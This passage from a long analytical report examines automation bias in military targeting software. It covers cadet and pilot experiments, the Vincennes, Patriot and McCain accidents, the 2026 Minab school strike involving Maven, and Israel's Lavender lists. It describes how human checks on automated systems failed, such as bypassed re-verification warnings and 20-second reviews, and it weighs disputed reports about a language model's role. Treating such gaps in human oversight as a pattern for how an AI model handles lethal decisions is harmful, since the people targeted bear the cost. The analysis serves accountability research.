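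Younger people may also accept less accurate AI. Nearly 500 trainee officers on American university programmes took an extended version of the survey in November 2023. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. These trainees will work as operators well before they are senior enough to attend a war college.

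### Can training reduce over-reliance?

The West Point results may mean that military education teaches people to question a machine. The best support for this hopeful interpretation comes from an older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people working alone and in two-person crews received different instructions. Training that explained automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Having a second crew member did not reduce either type of error.

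The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission, so its findings may not extend to errors of omission. Even if training fully explains the cadets' advantage, they might still overlook a launcher that the software failed to mark, because learning to question alerts does not obviously help when no alert appears.

The West Point study is limited evidence about the effect of training because cadets also differ from other young adults in how the academy selects them, their motivation and their choice of career. In the regression, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which suggests that classes about AI do not explain the gap. Broader military training or selection might explain it. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. A cheap next step would be to give classes of cadets the same training, with some randomly chosen to receive it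 before the test and the others after it.

Telling people that they are accountable may improve their performance less than armed forces hope. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Sceptics can reply that all these experiments leave out fatigue, pressure from superiors and heavy workloads. Nobody in the aircraft survey was eleven hours into a shift, had hundreds more targets waiting, or had to contradict a colonel who had already endorsed the recommendation. Kahn and colleagues also note that senior commanders could set procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the error would come from the commanders and not from a biased operator.

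The objection is a good reason not to treat 8.3% as the error rate of a wartime headquarters. It does not show that the true rate is higher, because experiments on workload have had mixed results. The two readings are also compatible. Training probably helps people resist wrong advice when they have the time and evidence to check it, but no experiment here tests whether it still helps after a week of night shifts.

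### What a field study would have to measure

A decisive study would plant known errors among the software's recommendations that serving military staff review during a long exercise. Researchers would count how many wrong recommendations the staff approved, how many correct ones they rejected, and how many real targets they missed when the software raised no alert. The same staff would also do some of the work without the software, so that researchers could compare their error rates with and without it.

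To separate the two interpretations, the researchers would randomly vary the training, the number of targets per shift, and whether a senior officer had already endorsed the recommendation. They would also compare the first hours of a shift with the last. They would need to log which records each person opened and for how long, because the pilots' false memories suggest that interviews alone would be unreliable.

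The study would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 90% takes about 200 wrong recommendations in each group, and more because the same people would review many of them. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, each group would need to review 10,000 recommendations, or 250 shifts of 40 recommendations each. Planting errors more often would shorten the study but could bias the result by making the staff more watchful.

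## What do the Vincennes, Patriot and McCain accidents show?

Three accidents in the US armed forces show how trained crews used complex software under real pressure, which the experiments could not reproduce. In each case, the design of a screen or control, chosen years earlier, made a mistake easier to make or harder to notice. The official inquiries explain the final minutes far better than they explain the design choices. They also provide no error rate, because mistakes that operators catch in time do not lead to inquiries.

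### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, believed he was firing at an F-14 fighter descending towards him.

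The ship's own data contradicted that belief. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and weapons control, and the Aegis tapes recorded the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the airliner's transponder, a radio that answers identification queries, sent the same code throughout. Both civilian and military aircraft use codes of that type.

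The Vincennes crew's identification of the airliner as an F-14 began with one code reading. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his screen followed the aircraft, but a separate code reader stayed pointed at the airport because operators had to change its range by hand. The code reader then displayed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions.

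Another operator then labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens that the captain shared with his senior staff. The screens did not show that the label rested on a momentary reading.

The reported descent is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a sailor who kept the senior staff informed about aircraft, began to announce a falling altitude 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The coordinator's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking his own console. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on what his staff told him. The large screens could not show live altitude. Cummings (2006) adds in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it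 out by comparing successive readings during a battle.

The inquiry never established why the coordinator was wrong. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that expectation. The coordinator may also have confused altitude with range, which really was falling as the airliner approached.

According to a later theory, the Vincennes crew mistook another aircraft's data for the airliner's because the airliner's track number had changed. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then adopted 4131, which a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had given it. A British warship soon reused 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway in which the crew asked about 4474 and received data on this other aircraft,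 which was landing on a carrier.

The inquiry's timeline supports part of the theory, because it shows that someone selected 4474 for five seconds when it referred to an aircraft at 11,900 feet. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, but an operator could still have used the old number. The timing is stronger evidence against the theory, since Aegis had dropped 4474 by about the time the coordinator's altitude reports went wrong. The theory might explain earlier remarks about a descent that some of the crew remembered, but it is unlikely to explain the ones that reached Rogers just before he fired.

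### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

The inquiry into the Vincennes accident supports the claim that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not the claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues make both claims in their CSET paper on automation bias, and together they can make the accident look like a case of people overruling a machine that was right. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and the regional task force's instructions classed every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

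Aegis therefore never gave the crew a civilian identification that they could reject. They overlooked a correct altitude reading and believed a misleading transponder reading, both of which came from machines. The doubts came from people on two ships. An officer on the Vincennes told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Sailors on the Sides recalled recognising it as a regular passenger flight and telling their superior, who did not remember hearing this.

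The commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that altitude alone would have determined Rogers's decision. The aircraft was still approaching, it had not answered any warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after first hearing of it.

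The RCA Corporation won the main contract for the Navy's Aegis system in 1969. Ding describes Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such a system during the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s Jaffe pressed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed RCA's written requirements and then came back for one meeting of a few hours.

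The inquiry concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that no US personnel had been negligent. But it also recommended that the Navy reconsider leaving altitude off the large screens and find a way to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted more "human engineering" of the displays. These recommendations come close to an admission that the design was bad, even if the system functioned as designed. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the report and none to RCA.

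In the first official account, Crowe repeated the crew's error and told the public that the aircraft had been diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. No officer or sailor was disciplined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, although the Pentagon promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Victims' families later sued the US government and companies that built Aegis.

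### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries, which were there to shoot down ballistic missiles, also shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado on 23 March, and both crew members died. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the F-16, but nobody was hurt.

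The batteries had no general air-defence role in Iraq, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The Patriot software classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Crews had little time to question those labels. The British inquiry, as Ding quotes it, found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Cummings says operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, though that figure may cover only the last step.

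The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, could not identify every cause of the Patriot accidents, but it found several weaknesses. The system that recognises friendly aircraft by their transponders performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Batteries also received so little information from other radars that a crew could be "very much alone". The panel also said that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

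This way of working suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to examine each target. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which sounds very safe. But the Patriots fired at only eleven targets in all, so nearly one in five of those targets was a friendly aircraft. (Ding puts the figure at a quarter, but that includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.)

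When real threats are rare, even a tiny error rate can mean that a large share of the alarms are false. The Army would have learned little about this danger from a test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft. The same problem affects software that searches a city for missile launchers, because almost all the trucks there are ordinary ones.

The Defense Science Board still judged the missile defence a "substantial success", because none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. But it recommended giving operators more control, and said this would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training.

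Patriot's main contractor was Raytheon, which had won a contract to modernise the software in 1985. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, recalled an early interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. Hawley said the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money. Ding also cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that tests had revealed the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training, so crews had no particular reason to doubt the system when it labelled something an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary mentions Raytheon only in a list of organisations that briefed the panel.

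### How the Army and Navy organised human control

Aegis and Patriot offer similar degrees of automation. With either system, people can identify each aircraft themselves or let the software do it. The software can then recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire on its own unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues at CSET argue that the Navy and the Army still divided the work between people and software very differently.

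The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot in its 2002 guidance. Army training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to fire early and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, Patriot only recommended targets and a person confirmed the wrong one, so having a human in the loop did not prevent an error of commission.

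The Navy preferred human decisions. It assigned several sailors to identify aircraft, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and warned them that the identification equipment might malfunction. The CSET paper uses the Vincennes to show that people trained to be sceptical of a system may fail to use its correct information.

The evidence for the Navy half of this comparison is weaker. The training manual the paper quotes dates from 1991, three years after the accident, and the crew of the Vincennes trusted the code reader too much. Although the Navy left the decision to people, the same manual pushed them towards one answer by telling them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact did not send the correct response.

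Although one ship in a gunfight, the Vincennes, and a few Patriot batteries waiting for missiles cannot show which arrangement is safer, comparing them shows that similar automation can lead to very different working habits. A supplier that relies on human supervision to make its product safe therefore needs to know which mode the buyer will use by default and what the buyer will teach operators about the product's faults.

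### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The McCain accident involved a navigation system that carried out the crew's steering commands, not a decision-support system that recommended whom to attack. The accident still matters for suppliers of decision-support systems because the crew depended on a company's screens to know what the navigation system was doing and who was in charge of it.

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near Singapore and hit an oil tanker, the Alnic MC. Ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the ship's commander, Alfredo Sanchez, had switched the navigation system to a backup mode. This removed built-in safeguards and allowed crew members in different parts of the ship to take over the steering. The crew then became confused about which station controlled the thrust of each propeller. They were using touch screens, which give an operator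 less tactile feedback than mechanical throttles.

The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted the design as well as the crew, concluding that the touch-screen system "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision" (quoted in Ding). It also found that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued, and several investigations criticised their training.

Some of the crew's risky habits were responses to the design. Sanchez had got used to the backup mode partly because some automated functions had been hard to understand during sea trials. Operators told the Navy's investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. They also ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to interpret.

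Northrop Grumman built the system under a contract the Navy announced in 2008. *Is poor software design/testing the REAL cause of the USS McCain crash?* (Lofgren, 2019) quotes an account saying that technicians replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls about a year before the collision. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in human factors (the study of how people use equipment), and replacing the throttles with touch screens went against their principles and the Pentagon's standards.

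After the McCain accident, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls. It dismissed the ship's top officers, but Ding points out that the officials and companies responsible for the software faced no such consequences. In 2019 the Navy announced that Northrop Grumman would simplify the touch screens and add physical throttles.

### Did late feedback from users cause the accidents?

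Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that such accidents stem from how the armed forces buy software. Under the "waterfall" method, the buyer fixes the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and its future operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. As a result, confusing screens and known faults remain, and developers learn too late how crews will use the product. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which the earliest design stage accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety.

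One of his clearest examples is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Raytheon's software made the tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long without restarting it. A few conversations with crews might have corrected that assumption.

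Other researchers usually start their explanations with events after a system has entered service. According to *normal accident theory*, accidents are inevitable in complex systems where one small failure can quickly set off others. Work on *high-reliability organisations* emphasises experienced staff and a culture of learning from mistakes. Ding accepts that both apply to these accidents, but thinks they neglect what the buyer and the contractor decided before any crew received the system.

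The McCain collision fits the argument best. The Navy asked its crews about the controls only after ten sailors had died, and their answers led to a change in the throttles that the Navy could have made at the start. Fatigue and poor training also contributed, so better throttles might not have prevented the collision.

In the Vincennes case, RCA did not follow early advice from someone who had used similar equipment at sea. More consultation would not have helped if managers were free to ignore it. The Pentagon's software standard also limited how far designers and users could work together to revise the requirements, so RCA did not choose the development process alone.

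It is also uncertain whether Jaffe's indicator would have saved Flight 655, because the coordinator misreported an altitude that was already on his console, and the air-warfare adviser did not look at his own console. A "climbing" label on the large screens would have been more likely to help. Training also mattered, because the officer who had to authorise the missiles had not finished qualifying for the job and repeatedly pressed buttons that only brought up the message "select weapon".

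In the Patriot case, training exercises provided feedback before the war by exposing the poor identification of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Ding's theory can explain this if a late correction was too expensive, but the record is just as consistent with the Pentagon giving the problem too little priority. Ding also describes the identification technology as Raytheon's, whereas the Defense Science Board treats combat identification as a weakness beyond Patriot. The loss of the F/A-18 fits normal accident theory better, as Ding acknowledges. Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce a false missile track, which developers would have struggled to foresee.

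In the Vincennes and Patriot cases, people reported problems in time, but nobody with the power to change the product had to act on their reports. This suggests a different version of Ding's argument, that asking users earlier would help only if somebody also had to fix the problems they reported or explain in writing why not.

Ding's evidence that another method works better is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which builds products in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the software, liaison officers relayed what the planners needed, and the team made several fixes within 12 hours. The airlift evacuated more than 120,000 people.

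That shows how useful close contact between developers and users can be, but it is one success in a 17-day operation. A fault in a flight-planning tool might leave an aircraft without a refuelling tanker, whereas a weapons system can kill people within a minute of a mistake. Frequent updates can also introduce new faults.

The waterfall method was also the normal way to build military software, so it produced systems with good safety records as well as the ones in Ding's study. A fair test would compare accident rates for similar systems built by each method, but Ding has no such figures. The Pentagon's newer software acquisition pathway may eventually provide them, although the National Academies report that the Pentagon has had only limited experience of moving programmes onto it.

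## What do recent wars show about AI-assisted targeting?

The Pentagon has still not published its inquiry into the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. It published its inquiry into the Vincennes within two months. Journalists have reconstructed much of what went wrong in Minab, mostly from anonymous officials. Their accounts agree that the target information was years out of date, but differ on whether people relied on software to detect this.

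The strike killed 156 people, 120 of them children, by the final count of Minab's prosecutor. Other counts range from about 150 to 180.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the base's outer wall. By October 2016, a new wall separated it from the rest of the base, and it had three entrances of its own, none with a military checkpoint. A football pitch was visible from above by August 2017, and by 2018 the yard walls were pink and blue. The school had a website, and Reuters later found the school in Iranian business listings.

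An American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the database from which the US military develops strike targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) gives the same account, but the senators took it from press reports, so it is not separate confirmation.

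The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Anyone planning a large campaign therefore had good reason to expect some entries to be outdated, even without knowing which ones.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the wall, the pitch and the painted yards had appeared. Unless the images were too coarse, someone comparing them with a 2013 image could have seen that the site had changed. Old imagery is therefore only part of the explanation. Someone also had to re-examine the site and enter the result in the right database.

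It is unclear what the entry called the building. The Decoder describes a naval facility, but two people told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that intelligence staff had tagged the school as a factory or an arms depot. If one entry covered the whole base, somebody should have split it when the wall went up. A separate "arms depot" entry would be worse, because it would mean somebody had recorded a military purpose for this particular building.

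### From the list to the launch

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who say the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. It probably came from a list that the United States has compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. On this account, AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, so software probably did not find this one.

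Officials told Bloomberg that President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. They called the result a "cascade of preventable failures" (*Inside the U.S. 'Kill Chain' That Destroyed an Iranian School*, 18 September 2026).

The senators point out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Both statements may be right, because a headquarters can plan for weeks and still have to add targets in the last few days. But a late rush is a weaker excuse for a target that had been on the list for years.

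US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They hit 13,000 over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the average.

Central Command also had only one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties, according to a US official who spoke to NPR (2026). NPR reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm office by about 90% and fired many military lawyers. NPR did not blame the strike on the cuts, but officials cited by Bloomberg later listed them among the causes.

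Some of the shortage of targeting staff went back years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Target vetting is optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, but it remains unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process.

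Albergotti's sources said people would also have reviewed the targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. If they had spotted anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. The sources were describing common practice, and none of them could say whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab.

If that is how the check works, the order is a problem, because the software best placed to notice a new wall would run only after a person had become suspicious. A reviewer who believed the label would never have requested the check.

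CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that senior commanders had also bypassed repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. In a later CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, two of the sources said the prompts were bypassed for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

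Suppose that 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried a warning and that each took half an hour to recheck. The 400 and the half hour are illustrative, since nobody has published the real figures. Skipping the rechecks would then have saved commanders 200 person-hours, the work of about nine people doing two twelve-hour shifts each, which is not much for a headquarters preparing a war. Rechecking would have taken longer if each target needed a new satellite image, but commanders could then have postponed strikes on the targets that nobody had rechecked.

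The missiles reached the base at about 11:22 a.m. Nine strikes landed within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly. That finding concerns the state as a whole and does not establish what any particular analyst or commander knew.

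US forces could also have noticed the morning's mistake. At 1:47 p.m., Iranian media began reporting that a girls' school had been bombed. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that US forces had an opportunity to reassess the target before further strikes.

### Did staff expect Maven to catch the error?

The most direct allegation comes from Bloomberg, which reported that officials listed over-reliance on AI among the causes and that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

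If both statements are accurate, each side thought the check was the other's responsibility, and nobody was doing it. Staff would have taken the lack of a warning to mean the entry was current. The medical students in the prescribing experiment made a similar error when their software failed to flag a dangerous drug, though they at least had a reference guide one click away.

The staff's expectation may have been unreasonable, or the product may have encouraged it. To judge that, one would need to know whether Maven displayed the date of the last inspection, what Palantir promised in its training materials, and whether Central Command had ever asked for such a warning. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in March that AI had "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" the campaign. Such public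 praise could lead people to expect the product to do more than it does, although there is no evidence that it influenced the staff.

Albergotti reached nearly the opposite conclusion in March. He reported that the people who gather intelligence and build target lists were at fault, and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

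Albergotti's account is convincing about where the error began. People had put the Revolutionary Guard base on the list, and the wrong information would have existed without Maven. His account is less convincing as evidence that the software was not at fault. Most of his sources are anonymous, several were explaining how targeting normally works, and he was writing before the inquiry had delivered its findings to Central Command. He also describes the worry that, as AI compiles targets faster, reviewers may not keep up and may approve targets without enough time to vet them.

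Software can still be at fault when its users are also to blame. Mapping software can carry out every instruction correctly and still show a false label without its date. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials defended the AI systems to O'Connor (2026), saying that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Vincennes inquiry reached a similar conclusion about Aegis but still recommended changes to its displays.

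The claim that AI would have caught the error is plausible but untested. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic cross-check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. This might well have worked in Minab, where the school was easy to find online, but it would be less likely to catch a village school with no website. Staff would be more likely to assume that an unflagged target was safe to strike, so they would need to know which kinds of school the check misses.

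### Can all three accounts be true?

The three explanations are compatible if they describe different people. Analysts failed for several years to correct the database. Commanders bypassed general warnings about old intelligence. Staff later in the process assumed that Maven would flag outdated entries.

CNN's sources describe warnings that appeared, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's sources, who describe staff counting on software to provide them. The warnings may have appeared in a database or planning tool that the staff in Bloomberg's account did not use. CNN's reports mention "critical databases" and a target-development platform, neither of which is clearly Maven. Commanders may also have dismissed the warnings for many targets at once, before the people who handled the Minab strike saw the file. Or one of the accounts could be wrong.

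CNN's reporting is harder to reconcile with a detail in Albergotti's. Albergotti wrote that people checking the site against old information had almost no reason to suspect it wasn't military. A prompt to re-verify the intelligence would have given them one. Both accounts can be true only if the prompt never reached those reviewers.

Staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance relied on software too much, while commanders who dismissed a correct automated warning relied on it too little, perhaps because they were in a hurry rather than because they distrusted it. Both errors may have contributed to the same strike, in which case teaching scepticism towards AI would have addressed only the overreliance.

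Whether the decision to bypass the warnings can be defended also depends on how common they were. If MIDB contains as many old entries as the Syrian experience suggests, a warning about age might have appeared on a large share of the targets, and people soon learn to click past a message they see hundreds of times. If it appeared on only a few dozen targets, the decision is much harder to defend. The number of first-day targets that carried a warning is probably the most useful figure the Pentagon could release.

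Reports also disagree about the language model's role. The Decoder wrote that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reported that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

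Anthropic has an obvious interest in that denial, which is also consistent with Claude having summarised or ranked targets already on a list. The figure of 1,000 is doubtful too, because it matches the number of targets US forces struck that day, and planners had presumably chosen many of those long before. There is no public evidence that any language model's output led to the strike on the school, but the public record doesn't rule it out.

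The evidence for each step varies a good deal.

| Claim about Minab | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base | Satellite images; the school's website | Anyone can check it |
| A US missile hit the building it was aimed at | Video, missile fragments, the UN mission, US officials | Strong, though the Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder | Unnamed sources |
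| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Three people who spoke to CNN | Unnamed sources |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old information | Bloomberg's investigation | Unnamed officials; Palantir says the task was not its own |
| Central Command used the formal vetting process | None either way | Unknown |

### What happened to the inquiry?

The New York Times (2026) reported that in March the military's investigators were examining the work of Central Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The geospatial agency is responsible for Maven's computer-vision models. Democracy Now! reported at the end of March that the Pentagon was also investigating whether Maven had played a part.

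A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. An official attributed the delay since then to mistakes that went back years and whose causes needed further examination, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, as Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) recounts. Later in November, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, and there have been no reports since then of the report's release.

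The secrecy may have affected the war itself. CNN's sources said that Central Command had let only a few officers see the interviews with those involved, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them. Military leaders had also not ordered the broader intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source defended this by saying that the review could not run at the same time as an independent inquiry. But if outdated entries and a bypassed warning caused the Minab strike, other targets on the same list carried the same risk, and the people approving them needed to know that immediately.

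In a letter of 24 July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a doubtful target, and what happens to the target afterwards. The answers would show whether the analyst in 2019 used the wrong tool or had no suitable tool to use. The inquiry would also need the system's logs to settle the question about Maven, including what the screen displayed about the entry's age, who opened the entry, and who dismissed a warning. The pilots' false memories suggest that interviews alone would be a poor substitute for these logs.

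### What did the speed achieve?

Maven's error rate cannot be calculated from the Minab strike, which hit one building among 13,000 targets and became known because so many children died. Nobody has published how many other strikes relied on outdated entries, or how many bad targets reviewers removed in time. Without these numbers, especially the second, it is impossible to say how well the human checks worked.

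Speed helped in some parts of the campaign. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time it took to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew flying towards a missile battery could die if it waited for someone to double-check the warning.

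The school had stood in the same place for years and would still have been there the next day, whereas a mobile launcher may drive away while an analyst asks for a second image. A delay would usually matter much less for a building on a list compiled over decades, unless the people or equipment inside were about to leave. Approving both kinds of target at the same speed therefore makes little sense, and planners could have saved the quickest reviews for targets that move.

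Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In his view, leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victury". If so, the pressure on reviewers came from how commanders measured success. Better software warnings would help only if commanders accepted shorter target lists when many warnings appeared.

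A Lawfare article on the strike identifies bad data as the likely cause and argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. The reports about Minab mostly support that, since an analyst had noticed the school and the planning tools reportedly warned about old intelligence. The unlinked databases are an exception, because headquarters staff had no way of seeing the note, however committed they were.

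### How did Israeli staff review Lavender's recommendations?

The Israeli military has used several targeting systems in Gaza, including the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which lists people. The military developed Lavender itself, so the case shows little about commercial suppliers, but it is directly relevant to how meaningful human approval is when a list is very long.

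The main account comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system was right about 90% of the time. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

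The Israeli military disputed this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

The two sides disagree on some points and address different things on others. A rule can require an independent examination while a unit under pressure completes it in 20 seconds, so both descriptions could be accurate. The dispute over whether Lavender identified suspects or only organised information about them is harder to resolve without the software, its outputs or a record of its use. The six officers' accounts are good evidence that some staff worked as they described, but they cannot establish how common this was.

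If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. The military did not strike everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people attacked. Even a reviewer who performed the reported check perfectly could catch almost none of these errors, because the check only confirms that a target is male. It removes women whom the system marked by mistake, but not a man whom the system confused with a militant, or a male civil defence worker whose phone use resembled a militant's.

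The sample had a similar weakness. An accuracy of 90% across the whole group does not show which tenth is wrong. It might justify using the list to decide whom to investigate first, but to justify an attack on one person, an analyst needs evidence about that person, which the officers said they no longer had to examine.

If the officers are right, their commanders decided how much to trust the system and set a pace that left no time to question it. An analyst who doubted a name would have had little opportunity to act on the doubt, so it would be misleading to describe this simply as automation bias among the analysts. Unlike the cadets and students in the experiments, who could have checked and chose not to, the analysts in the officers' account of Gaza were following an army procedure that left out checking.

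## Which interface choices change how operators behave?

Even when a procedure gives operators time to check, the interface limits what they can find out. Experiments support some interface changes, such as showing the reasons behind a recommendation. The case for others, such as showing how old a record is, is based mainly on past accidents and common sense.

### What the screen shows, and how old it is

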